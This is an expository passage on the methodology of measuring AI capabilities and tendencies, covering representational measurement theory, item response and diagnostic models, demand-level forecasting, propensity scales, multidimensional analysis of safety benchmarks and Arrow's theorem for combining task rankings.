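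Forecasts depend on the scale. Suppose a system's score rises from 50 to 73 per cent in a year. Adding another 23 percentage points gives a forecast of 96 per cent for the following year. On the Rasch model's scale, which is the logarithm of the odds, the score rose from 0 to about 1, and an equal rise gives a forecast of 88 per cent. Forecasters have to choose a scale, but they can check their choice against the following year's score.

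The sixth reason requires a formal theory almost by definition. Suppes, in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, calls this the problem of representation, and the representational theory exists to solve it. Researchers often ignore the problem. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey of 38 papers that used rating scales such as 1 to 5. The researchers treated the steps between ratings as equal in 31 of them, and justified doing so in only one. However, Stevens's scale types from 1946 are enough to explain this mistake.

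### Declaring what a number means

To make researchers state such assumptions, Perrier suggests attaching a declaration with four parts to every measurement claim:

- the empirical system, which is the set of things measured and the observable relations between them;
- the numerical system, which is the set of numbers, their order and any operations on them, such as addition;
- the mapping *f*, which gives each thing a number;
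- the allowed transformations, which are all the changes to the numbers that preserve their empirical content.

Writing *a* ≼ *b* for "*a* has no more of the property than *b*", the mapping must satisfy:

*a* ≼ *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*)

The second inequality in Perrier's paper is reversed, and a formula for performance on a single task has the same problem. As written, both would give more capable systems lower numbers. This must be a slip, because the paper describes the mapping as order-preserving.

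Energy use fits the declaration well. The things measured are runs of AI systems on a particular computer, and an engineer can compare their energy use with a meter. The numbers are zero and the positive real numbers, with their usual order and addition. The mapping gives each run its energy in kilowatt-hours, and when one run follows another, their energies add up:

*f*(*a* followed by *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

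The only transformation allowed is multiplying by a positive number. For example, two runs that use 2 and 1.5 kilowatt-hours use 7.2 and 5.4 megajoules, and the first uses a third more than the second in either unit.

Even here, filling in the declaration raises useful questions. Two runs on the same computer at the same time share its idle power, so together they may use less energy than they would separately. The engineer has to specify how the runs are combined and whether the meter covers the cooling. But a good engineer would probably ask these questions anyway, and physicists settled long ago what energy is.

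"A is more capable than B" is much harder to declare. The things measured are AI systems, but it's unclear how to observe the relation "at least as capable as". We can compare the lengths of two rods by holding them side by side, but to compare the capability of two systems we first have to choose some tasks.

An evaluator could pick one test and define "at least as capable" as "scores at least as high". The declaration then succeeds because numerical scores are already ordered. But the relation was supposed to justify the scores, and this definition derives it from them. The same method would let an evaluator define capability by the number of commas in each system's answers.

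Random variation makes the choice of relation difficult even for a single task. Suppose that three systems each have three equally likely scores on it:

| System | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings of their scores, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. If "more capable" means "usually scores higher", the order is circular and no mapping can preserve it. If it means "has a higher average", all three are equal. Perrier also mentions stochastic dominance, which ranks A at least as high as B only if A is at least as likely to reach every possible score. By that standard, no two of these systems are comparable. An evaluator making a declaration would have to choose among these relations, which is useful, but the formal theory doesn't determine which of them is capability.

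Testing several tasks creates another problem, because different systems may be good at different tasks. Jo and Wilson add that different theories of capability define different constructs, and that scores for different constructs are not directly comparable.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) think that evaluators are missing a theory of what makes tasks hard. They imagine people who know nothing about thermal expansion and want to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. These people dip in some glass tubes of unknown liquid, each with one mark, then a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. They record whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight results are positive, so they conclude that the tea's temperature is 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher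 figure, but the figure also depends on what they happened to dip in. Voudouris and colleagues say that a score of 62.5 per cent on a mathematics benchmark has the same fault.

Their alternative is to treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which people can measure by finding the force that breaks it. Evaluators would choose a feature that makes tasks harder and that they can measure without looking at any system's answers, such as the number of digits in a multiplication problem. They would then vary that feature and measure how the chance of success changes. If system A multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly half the time, and system B reaches that rate only with seven-digit numbers, an evaluator can define a scale measured in digits.

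Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features matter for mathematics in general, or for hacking or deception. The declaration for capability therefore cannot be completed without a theory of capability, and further axioms about measurement would not supply one.

### Does measurability exclude anything?

Perrier also proposes a test from measure theory for whether a measurement is well defined. Let Ω be the set of all possible states of an AI system. Let 𝓕 be a collection of subsets of Ω, called events, that satisfies the usual rules of probability theory. (For example, if a set of states is an event, so are all the remaining states taken together.) An "AI observable" is a function φ that gives each state a real number and is measurable, which means that for every ordinary set *B* of numbers:

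φ⁻¹(*B*) ∈ 𝓕

The left-hand side is the set of all states whose number is in *B*. So for every statement such as "the value is above 0.8", the states that make it true must form an event. Perrier thinks this condition could help expose ill-defined measurements, because people would have to turn vague notions such as "understanding" or "consciousness" into measurable functions before comparing systems on them.

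Whether the condition excludes anything depends on which sets count as events. A digital computer has finitely many states, and the usual choice for a finite set is to count every subset as an event. Every function is then measurable, because φ⁻¹(*B*) is always a subset of Ω. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, calls such functions "trivially measurable". Someone could label each state "understands" or "doesn't understand" by coin toss, and the result would be a valid AI observable. Some functions on infinite sets fail the condition, but they are mathematical curiosities, and they don't fail because they are vague.

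Perrier describes the events as those that people can distinguish through measurement, and on this reading some properties fail the condition. For example, a system might have three possible states when it responds to a certain kind of question: it reasons its way to the right answer, recalls the right answer from its training data, or gets the answer wrong. A test that records only whether the answer is right can't distinguish the first two. "Answers correctly" is then measurable, but "reasons" isn't, because the reasoning state on its own is not an event. A second test could use new questions that the system can answer only by reasoning. Together, the two tests distinguish all three states, so "reasons" becomes measurable.

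Mathematicians write σ(*X*) for the events that a test *X* can distinguish. *Multiple testing* (2026) defines it as the smallest suitable collection of events for which *X* is measurable. A function is measurable with respect to σ(*X*) exactly when it can be calculated from the result of *X*, so it must assign the same number to any two states with the same test result. This requirement can catch real mistakes. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that if a benchmark draws on several abilities, two systems can have the same total score but different ability profiles. The total alone is therefore not enough to measure a system's profile.

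But the condition can't show that a score has been given the wrong name. A test score is always measurable with respect to its own test, whether people call it "score" or "understanding". The second test above helped only because the example assumes that recall fails on new questions. A real evaluator would have to study reasoning and memory to find evidence for that.

### Are the measured properties real?

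If observables are limited to what tests can distinguish, a property that no current test can detect isn't an observable. Yet Perrier holds that AI systems have stable, hidden attributes, and a realist of this kind would expect some of them to exist before anyone can test for them. Perrier calls this position "methodological realism" and treats consistent, successful predictions from a measurement model as evidence that the attribute is real. Elsewhere Perrier leans away from realism, saying for instance that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it.

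Successful prediction is weaker evidence for a hidden attribute than Perrier suggests. Truong and Koyejo explain that different hidden structures can imply the same pattern of answers. Systems that do well on algebra questions may also do well on geometry because one underlying ability produces both results, or because the two skills are directly linked and there is no such ability. Models based on these two explanations can fit the same data almost equally well.

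Researchers could use Perrier's declaration without accepting this realism. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) note that people who don't believe in real quantities can treat measurement theory as the study of how to assign concepts systematically to predict, compare and explain things.

### Five layers, from chips to society

Perrier divides AI into five layers, because a method that suits one part may not suit another:

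| Layer | Examples of what people measure | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Voltage, power, heat | Engineers have instruments and standard units |
| Systems | Delays, throughput, reliability of software | Established performance metrics exist |
| Algorithm or model | Weights, gradients | The numbers are available, but their meaning is often unclear |
| Task or behaviour | Answers, actions, accuracy | People can count successes but must infer capability |
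| Context | Cooperation between systems, alignment with human values | Definitions are still changing, and psychometrics is the closest model |

The model layer shows why direct access doesn't guarantee a useful measurement. Developers can read a network's weights exactly, but in many common networks they can double all the weights going into an artificial neuron, halve those coming out, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A statement about the size of those weights can therefore become false even though the system behaves the same. The representational theory's idea of allowed transformations is useful here because it helps researchers look for statements that remain true after such changes.

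The layers are a sensible way to sort existing methods. Connecting them would be more ambitious, but people want to know, for example, what a pattern in the weights implies about a system's behaviour. Perrier says a full theory should offer principles for combining measurements from different layers, but does not provide them. Researchers have found some connections without such a theory. The best known are scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's error in predicting text. Researchers found these laws largely by running experiments and fitting curves.

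### What would be new

Perrier concedes that purely axiomatic frameworks are often too rigid for systems as complex as AI and may be of little use. Perrier also concedes that many measurements don't require measure theory directly, that the people who make them needn't know it, and that the main thing unique to AI would be the combination of parts from existing fields.

Other researchers are already adapting the same parts. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies established principles of psychological measurement to artificial agents, and Truong and Koyejo build much of their textbook on item response theory and related models. A distinct theory for AI would therefore need something these works lack, most obviously principles that connect the layers. Without those, Perrier's argument supports a common vocabulary and a rule that researchers state their assumptions, which would be worth having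 but would not amount to a new theory.

Perrier promised a more extensive treatment, which doesn't seem to have appeared. *Elija Perrier*, a publication list on the website csauthors.net that runs to October 2025, doesn't include one. The closest work is narrower and concerns whether AI agents keep a stable identity. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define five scores, including one for persistence. An agent describes its identity and goals in several sessions, and *d* is the distance between two descriptions. The score is the average, over each pair of consecutive sessions, of:

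1 − *d*(this session, next session)/(*d*ₘₐₓ + ε)

Here *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest distance between any two of that agent's descriptions, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one agent's three descriptions all differ by 0.01. Every distance equals the maximum, so its score is almost 0. Another agent's description changes by 0.9 after the first session and then stays the same. Its score is about 0.5, although it changed far more. The formula scales each agent's changes by that agent's own largest change, so it can't be used to compare agents.

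This counts in favour of declarations, because anyone who had to write down the relation "is at least as stable as" and check that the scores preserve it would probably have noticed the problem.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to an AI observable. They define an agent's state by the text the model is processing, its stored memory, its policy settings and any retrieved documents. Parts of the agent's identity, such as its name, role and safety constraints, can each be active or inactive in a given state. A weak score is the share of time windows in which every part is active at some step. A strong score is the share in which all parts are active at the same step. If an agent's name is active only at the first step, its role only at the second and its constraints only at the third, that window counts towards the weak score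 but not the strong one. Such an agent could answer separate questions about itself correctly and still never have all the relevant information available when it acts.

Developers could calculate both scores from an agent's logs, and the proportions have a clear meaning. But a part can count as active because, for example, the word "privacy" appears in the agent's instructions, even though that doesn't show the model will follow the privacy instruction.

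### Has anyone proved a representation theorem?

A representation theorem for capability would prove that observable comparisons between AI systems can be represented on a numerical scale. No one appears to have proved one for language models. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out four axioms for measures of capability, but it starts by giving every system a score between 0 and 1 on each task, and a representation theorem would have to justify such numbers first.

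Research on search engines offers a real precedent. Two common measures of a search are precision (*P*), the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall (*R*), the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves. According to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen used additive conjoint measurement to derive measures of effectiveness from an order on pairs of these values. Later researchers proved when such evaluation measures form interval scales. AI researchers still use a descendant of van Rijsbergen's work, the F₁ score:

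1/F₁ = ½(1/*P*) + ½(1/*R*)

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, F₁ is 0.53. If we take reciprocals, the contributions of precision and recall add up, which is the kind of structure researchers look for in conjoint measurement. But precision and recall are proportions calculated from counts, so applying the theorem here doesn't involve measuring a hidden ability.

The nearest result for language models is in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that a system's total score contains all the information its answers carry about its ability. From this the paper derives a single underlying ability and, using a theorem published in 1995, the Rasch model. The result concerns a statistical model rather than observed comparisons, and a benchmark that tests several abilities would violate the assumption. Still, the result can help find faulty questions.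 If the assumption holds, systems that do better on the rest of the test shouldn't do worse on any particular question. When they do, the question may have a fault, such as a wrong answer key.

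## Does every test score already assume a theory of what capability is?

An evaluator who reports a score of 82 per cent as a measure of ability treats every question as equally informative and ignores which ones the system got right. Jo and Wilson argue that doing so amounts to holding a theory of capability, and that most AI evaluators hold this theory without having chosen it.

They contrast broad benchmarks with a program that detects a rare disease. Doctors agree that the program should find the disease when it is present and avoid false alarms, so they can tell good metrics from bad ones. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99.9 per cent accurate but misses every case. Nobody has an equally clear idea of what a high score on a broad language-model benchmark should mean. A single question in MMLU-Pro may require factual recall, command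 of language and several kinds of reasoning, and a higher total doesn't show which of them improved.

### Three models of a test

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. Jo and Wilson think nearly all AI evaluations use this model, because evaluators average the answers and report the result. But the true score is by definition a long-run average, so evaluators can calculate it without assuming anything about ability. They start to rely on a theory when they call that average a capability.

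Item response theory separates the system from the questions. The Rasch model gives each question a difficulty *b*, and the two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*. Write *L*(*z*) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance that a system with ability θ answers correctly is then:

*P* = *L*(*a*(θ − *b*))

A system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Discrimination, *a*, determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from the difficulty. If *a* is 2, a system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time and a system one unit below it 12 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

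Evaluators estimate these values from the answers of many systems. *Fluid Benchmarking*, a testing method from the US research institute Ai2, used public leaderboard results for this. Questions that few models answer correctly tend to get a high difficulty, and questions that sharply separate strong models from weak ones get a high discrimination.

Cognitive diagnostic models replace the scale with a list of skills, each of which a system either has or lacks. Somebody has to specify which skills each question needs. The chance of a right answer is:

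- 1 − *s* if the system has the required skills, where *s* is the chance of a slip;
- *g* if it doesn't, where *g* is the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. The evaluator must also decide whether a question needs all its listed skills or just one of them, as it might if it can be solved in several ways. Suppose a system with the required skills slips 10 per cent of the time, and one without them guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. A system that can add but not subtract then has a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly under the "all" rule and a 90 per cent chance under the "any" rule.

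### One set of answers, three conclusions

Suppose a test has four questions with discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. System C gets only the first two right and system D only the last two, so both score 50 per cent.

In the two-parameter model, once the question values are known, the answers bear on ability only through a weighted score, which adds up the discriminations of the questions a system got right. C's weighted score is 2 + 2 = 4, and D's is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The best estimate of a system's ability is the value at which the model would predict the weighted score it actually got. If all four questions have a difficulty of 0, that means solving:

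4*L*(2θ) + *L*(θ/2) = weighted score

The solutions are about 0.86 for C and −0.86 for D. Each has a standard error of about 0.93, so with four questions the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same pattern held over 400 questions, the estimates would stay the same and each standard error would fall to about 0.09.

In a diagnostic model, the first two questions might need only arithmetic and the last two only logic. If we start with even odds that a system has each skill and apply the slip and guess rates above, answering both of a skill's questions correctly raises the probability that the system has it to 95 per cent, and answering both wrongly lowers it to 2 per cent.

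| Model | System C | System D | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | 50% | 50% | A tie |
| Two-parameter model | 0.86 | −0.86 | C is more able |
| Diagnostic model | Arithmetic 95%, logic 2% | Arithmetic 2%, logic 95% | Each has a different skill |

To choose between these conclusions, an evaluator would need to know why the last two questions discriminate poorly. If they are badly worded, C probably deserves its lead. But the evaluator may have estimated the discriminations from a larger, mostly arithmetic test. Logic questions could then get low values because they had little to do with the rest of the test, and D would score lower because its strength is logic rather than arithmetic.

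The choice can reverse a ranking. System A scored 820 out of 1,000 and system B scored 790. Only A got 90 of the questions right that B missed, and B got 60 right that A missed. The questions that both got right add the same amount to each weighted score. If A's 90 questions have an average discrimination of 1 and B's 60 have an average of 1.6, they add 90 points to A's weighted score and 96 to B's, so B gets the higher ability estimate despite the lower score.

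Rasch abilities and average scores often rank systems the same way. In the Rasch model, all questions have the same discrimination, so two systems with the same number of right answers on the same test always get the same ability estimate. Consistent with this, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports identical rankings from the two measures on one dataset, with a correlation of 0.99. The model is more useful when systems answer different questions. An adaptive test gives each system the questions that reveal most about its ability, usually ones that are neither very easy nor very hard for it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that such a test had higher validity and less variance on MMLU with one-fiftieth of the questions.

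### Rewording the questions

All three models treat a system's unexpected mistakes as random noise, so Jo and Wilson adapt them to language models, whose accuracy can shift systematically with phrasing. For question *i* with the wording *x*ᵢ, they add a term to the classical equation:

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ

Here *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the amount by which that wording helps or hurts. A benchmark normally has one wording for each question, so the answers alone don't show how much of a score comes from ability and how much from wording. An evaluator can separate the two by assuming that the wording effects cancel out over all the natural ways of asking the question. But the wordings in a benchmark usually come from the same few writers, who may share a style that suits one model better than another.

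Jo and Wilson tested how much this matters with seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The eight tasks, which had 146 to 500 questions each, included deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically and which of two sentences is sarcastic. For every question, they compared a model's accuracy over 20 attempts at the original wording with its accuracy over 20 rewordings drawn at random from about 150. They also shuffled any answer options.

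Accuracy on the original wording differed from accuracy on the rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, while the largest Qwen and Gemma models scored higher. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model outscored the largest one on the original wording, and the smaller Gemma model outscored the larger one. Both rankings reversed on the rewordings.

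Accuracy on an individual question typically varied by 10 to 50 points around that question's average. Some of that spread is probably random, because the researchers appear to have put each rewording to a model only once. The shifts in average accuracy are better evidence. In a smaller trial with two of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and five rewordings per question, they were about 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. All these models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

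A rewording can also change the question by accident. One original question is whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". In Jo and Wilson's printed rewording, the choices are "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. This may be just a misprint, and people had checked the rewordings, but someone still has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing.

Jo and Wilson then analysed the results with four theories of capability. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, although item response theory often distinguished between them better, with fewer questions. The middle-sized Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a task about word categories, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier.

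The results differed most between a diagnostic model and a Bayesian network, which is similar but lets some skills depend on others. Both were applied to the same answers from the AI models. In the diagnostic model, poor film recommendations could be explained only by weaker social reasoning. The network also included world knowledge, so it could attribute many of the failures to missing knowledge, and it estimated the AI models' social reasoning to be much higher.

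Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of these theories is correct. They want evaluators to publish a card that states what a higher score means, which skills the questions require, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. The disagreement over social reasoning is a good reason to include the last item, because a single analysis wouldn't have revealed it.

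### Capability as a disposition

Jo and Wilson would accept an average as long as the evaluator says what it means, but Voudouris and colleagues argue that neither averages nor item response models measure capabilities. They argue that a capability is a disposition, so measuring it means varying the conditions thought to cause the behaviour, which neither method requires. They make the same argument about propensities, a system's tendencies, such as caution or flattery.

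Suppose an evaluator wants to measure a system's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and proposes that it depends on how confident the user sounds. The evaluator could have people rate the confidence of each message without seeing the replies, then measure how often the system gives in at each level. An average over all the messages would lose this information. If two systems each give in on 30 per cent of a mixed set of messages, one may do so only when users sound like experts, while the other may give in at random.

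Item response models include a difficulty for each question, but evaluators usually estimate it from systems' successes and failures. A high difficulty then means that systems tend to fail the question, but doesn't explain why. Evaluators also can't estimate a new question's difficulty this way until some systems have answered it.

The objection is sound for the standard models but doesn't apply to every version. Since the 1970s, psychometricians have had the linear logistic test model, which calculates a question's difficulty from features specified in advance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Voudouris co-authored, applies standard item response models to eight safety benchmarks, partly because many safety benchmarks duplicate one another. A model can help to find this overlap without explaining what causes the behaviour, so the two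 papers are compatible.

### Predicting success on new tasks

If the dispositional account is right, evaluators who describe what each question demands should better predict how systems will do on unfamiliar tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding what other people think. Each rubric rates demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A story in which a child looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

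The researchers ran 15 language models on these questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. An average score can't distinguish between questions in this way. A score of 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

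To test the predictions, the researchers trained a statistical model to use the demand levels to forecast whether each language model would answer a given question correctly. They added a 19th input for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this statistical model with a forecaster that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to forecast from the question's text.

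The measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy as the forecast, because the forecast is then the same for every question.

| Forecaster | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
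| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama predicted success as well as the demand levels did, without any explicit theory of capability. The theory seems to have helped when the researchers held back whole benchmarks. Forecasts from demand levels were also closer to the actual success rates on those benchmarks, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points, against 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

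Part of the advantage may arise because the large language model that assigned the demand levels understands questions better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A fairer comparison would have the same large model predict success directly. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the inputs were enough for predictions of similar quality, and they attribute an important share of the predictability to how guessable, unusual or long a question is, which they don't count as demands on knowledge or cognitive ability. The results are good evidence that describing questions in advance helps people predict success, but weaker evidence that these 18 scales are the right ones.

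On new benchmarks, the predictions deteriorated mainly for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. For GPT-4o, a large non-reasoning model, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the decline partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Today's models would answer most of the study's questions easily, so using the scales in the same way would require harder ones.

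ADeLe only partly follows the dispositional recipe. Its demand levels don't depend on any system's answers, but the researchers mostly compared existing questions, which differ in many ways at once. An experiment that changed one demand and kept the rest of the question the same would give better evidence about causes.

### Tendencies with a middle

More ability generally helps, but a tendency, such as willingness to take risks, can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best, but a very cautious system will take the first and a reckless one will take the third.

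The researchers therefore give each question a lower limit *b*₁ and an upper limit *b*₂, and multiply two curves:

*P* = *k* × *L*(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) × *L*(*a*(*b*₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and *k* adjusts the height so that the chance of success reaches 1 midway between the limits. If *b*₂ is infinitely high, so that no level of the tendency is too high, the formula becomes the two-parameter model for ability.

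Researchers instructed 12 language models to show four tendencies to different degrees, including caution about risk and a readiness to answer without enough knowledge. The correlation between the instructed and measured levels was 0.9 or more in most cases. In one of the exceptions, a model's measured introversion had a correlation of only 0.12 with the instructed level.

Adding ratings of the tendencies each question calls for improved prediction only slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added these ratings to a forecaster that used the 18 ADeLe demands and tested both versions on six existing benchmarks. When the forecaster had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the AUROC rose by 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. On benchmarks it hadn't seen, the AUROC rose by 0.019, and the forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models. The second result is statistically significant,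 but because the ratings described the questions rather than the models, it doesn't show that a tendency measured on one test predicts how a system will behave on another.

Rating the questions is difficult too. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for 28 tendencies, from altruism to the need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 questions to fit specified limits, and another rated nearly all of them without seeing those limits. On a seven-level scale, the ratings matched the limits exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The study checks only this agreement and doesn't measure the tendencies of any AI system.

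### Letting the answers reveal the abilities

ADeLe starts with a list of abilities, but an evaluator can also look for abilities in the pattern of answers. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, uses a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. The researchers fitted it to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to test reasoning and ten meant to test safety. They didn't give the program these labels. Every run produced two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety.

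Most benchmarks matched their intended purpose, but some didn't. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what.

WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, for example about biological agents. Ai2 scored it so that refusing or failing to provide the knowledge counts as the desired response. Scores were more closely related to reasoning than to safety, and models that reasoned better scored lower. A model can therefore get a good safety score on this test because it doesn't know much.

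Individual benchmarks could also mix abilities. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, results on most questions followed the safety dimension, but results on requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, followed it much less closely. This matters for methods that estimate a single ability for each model on each benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use such a method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and acknowledge that its estimates will blend two abilities if a question rewards both.

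People named the dimensions that the program found. Even the direction of a scale is arbitrary, and in one analysis a lower number meant a safer model. A stricter test is to propose a structure first and see whether it fits, because the data can then count against it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, uses both approaches. It lets the answers determine the dimensions, and it also fits one statistical model with separate abilities for ordinary, contextual and copyright requests, and another with seven abilities for different kinds of harm.

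### Can an evaluator do without the theory?

An evaluator can avoid assuming a theory of capability by claiming only that a system scored 82 per cent on this test. This operational view of measurement is consistent, but people who use the scores usually want more. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out, using a score to release a model or certify it as safe means reading it as a statement about a hidden property.

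Jo and Wilson consider a similar defence, that benchmarks are practical tools for quick comparisons. They accept such tools as legitimate but argue that people who use them still make assumptions about which variation matters and which is noise. That is true, but some of these assumptions need very little theory. A company choosing which wordings to include in a test can randomly sample its customers' messages, and then it doesn't need a theory of ability to decide how much weight to give each wording.

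Another option is to treat ability, difficulty and discrimination as parts of a forecasting formula and keep whichever formula predicts best. This is ordinary statistics, and it can settle many disputes between theories of capability. An evaluator could hide some answers and see whether a formula with one ability or two predicts them better. They could also test transfer by hiding whole benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues did. Jo and Wilson themselves allow that performance in actual use may be the "ultimate arbiter of success".

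A test score assumes a theory of capability only when someone interprets it as a measure of capability, and even then prediction can replace much of the theory. But the evaluator still has to choose what to predict, and a formula that works on familiar tasks may fail on new ones. The fine-tuned Llama predicted as well as the demand levels did until the benchmarks changed. Testing on held-out benchmarks reveals this problem only if they resemble the situations that matter, and some of those haven't arisen yet.

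A developer can also predict a model's scores well without knowing why it fails. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, one analysis attributed poor film recommendations to weak social reasoning, and the other attributed many of them to missing world knowledge. Even if both predicted the scores equally well, they would lead to different fixes. The developer could test the second explanation by adding facts about each film to the questions and seeing whether the recommendations improve.

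## What can a capability score tell us beyond which system is better?

Suppose that system A scores 99 per cent on one task and 50 per cent on another, while system B scores 90 and 60. B has the higher average accuracy. But many statistical models of ability work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on that scale A is well ahead:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean log-odds |
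|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 2.30 |
| System B | 90% | 60% | 75% | 1.30 |

Accuracy and log-odds rank the scores in the same order but space them differently. In percentage points, A leads by 9 on task 1 and B leads by 10 on task 2. In log-odds, A's lead is 2.40 and B's is 0.41, because raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by far more than raising it from 50 to 60 per cent does.

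If A had won both tasks, any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores would have left it ahead on each task, and therefore on average. The result depends on the scale because A won one task and lost the other, so an evaluator has to weigh the win against the loss.

Under the representational theory, an evaluator can say from the counts alone that B succeeds more often. A company that expects equal numbers of both tasks, and gains the same from every success, should choose B, which would complete 750 tasks out of 1,000 where A would complete 745. But to say that B has more ability, the evaluator needs a reason to think that equal steps in accuracy are equal steps in ability, and the scores don't provide one. Log-odds need the same kind of justification, and a single answer can change them a lot when accuracy is near 100%. If each task has 100 questions, one more wrong answer on task 1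 would lower A's mean log-odds as much as 17 more on task 2, and one more right answer on task 1 would make the mean infinite.

### When no single number will do

With three systems, the conflict between tasks can be worse. Suppose that X, Y and Z finish in these places:

| Place | Coding | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | X | Y |

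X beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Suppose an evaluator takes "better" to mean "wins most tasks" and wants to assign each system a number *f* that is higher for the better system. Then *f*(X) > *f*(Y) and *f*(Y) > *f*(Z), so *f*(X) must be greater than *f*(Z). But Z beats X, so *f*(Z) must also be greater than *f*(X). No numbers can satisfy both requirements. The evaluator could still publish average scores, but these would represent a different relation, and the winner might depend on the choice of scale.

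Political theorists know this pattern as a majority cycle. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and AI models as candidates, which lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns benchmarks that combine the rankings from several tasks into one. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining them can meet all of these conditions:

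- No single task always determines the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible set of rankings.

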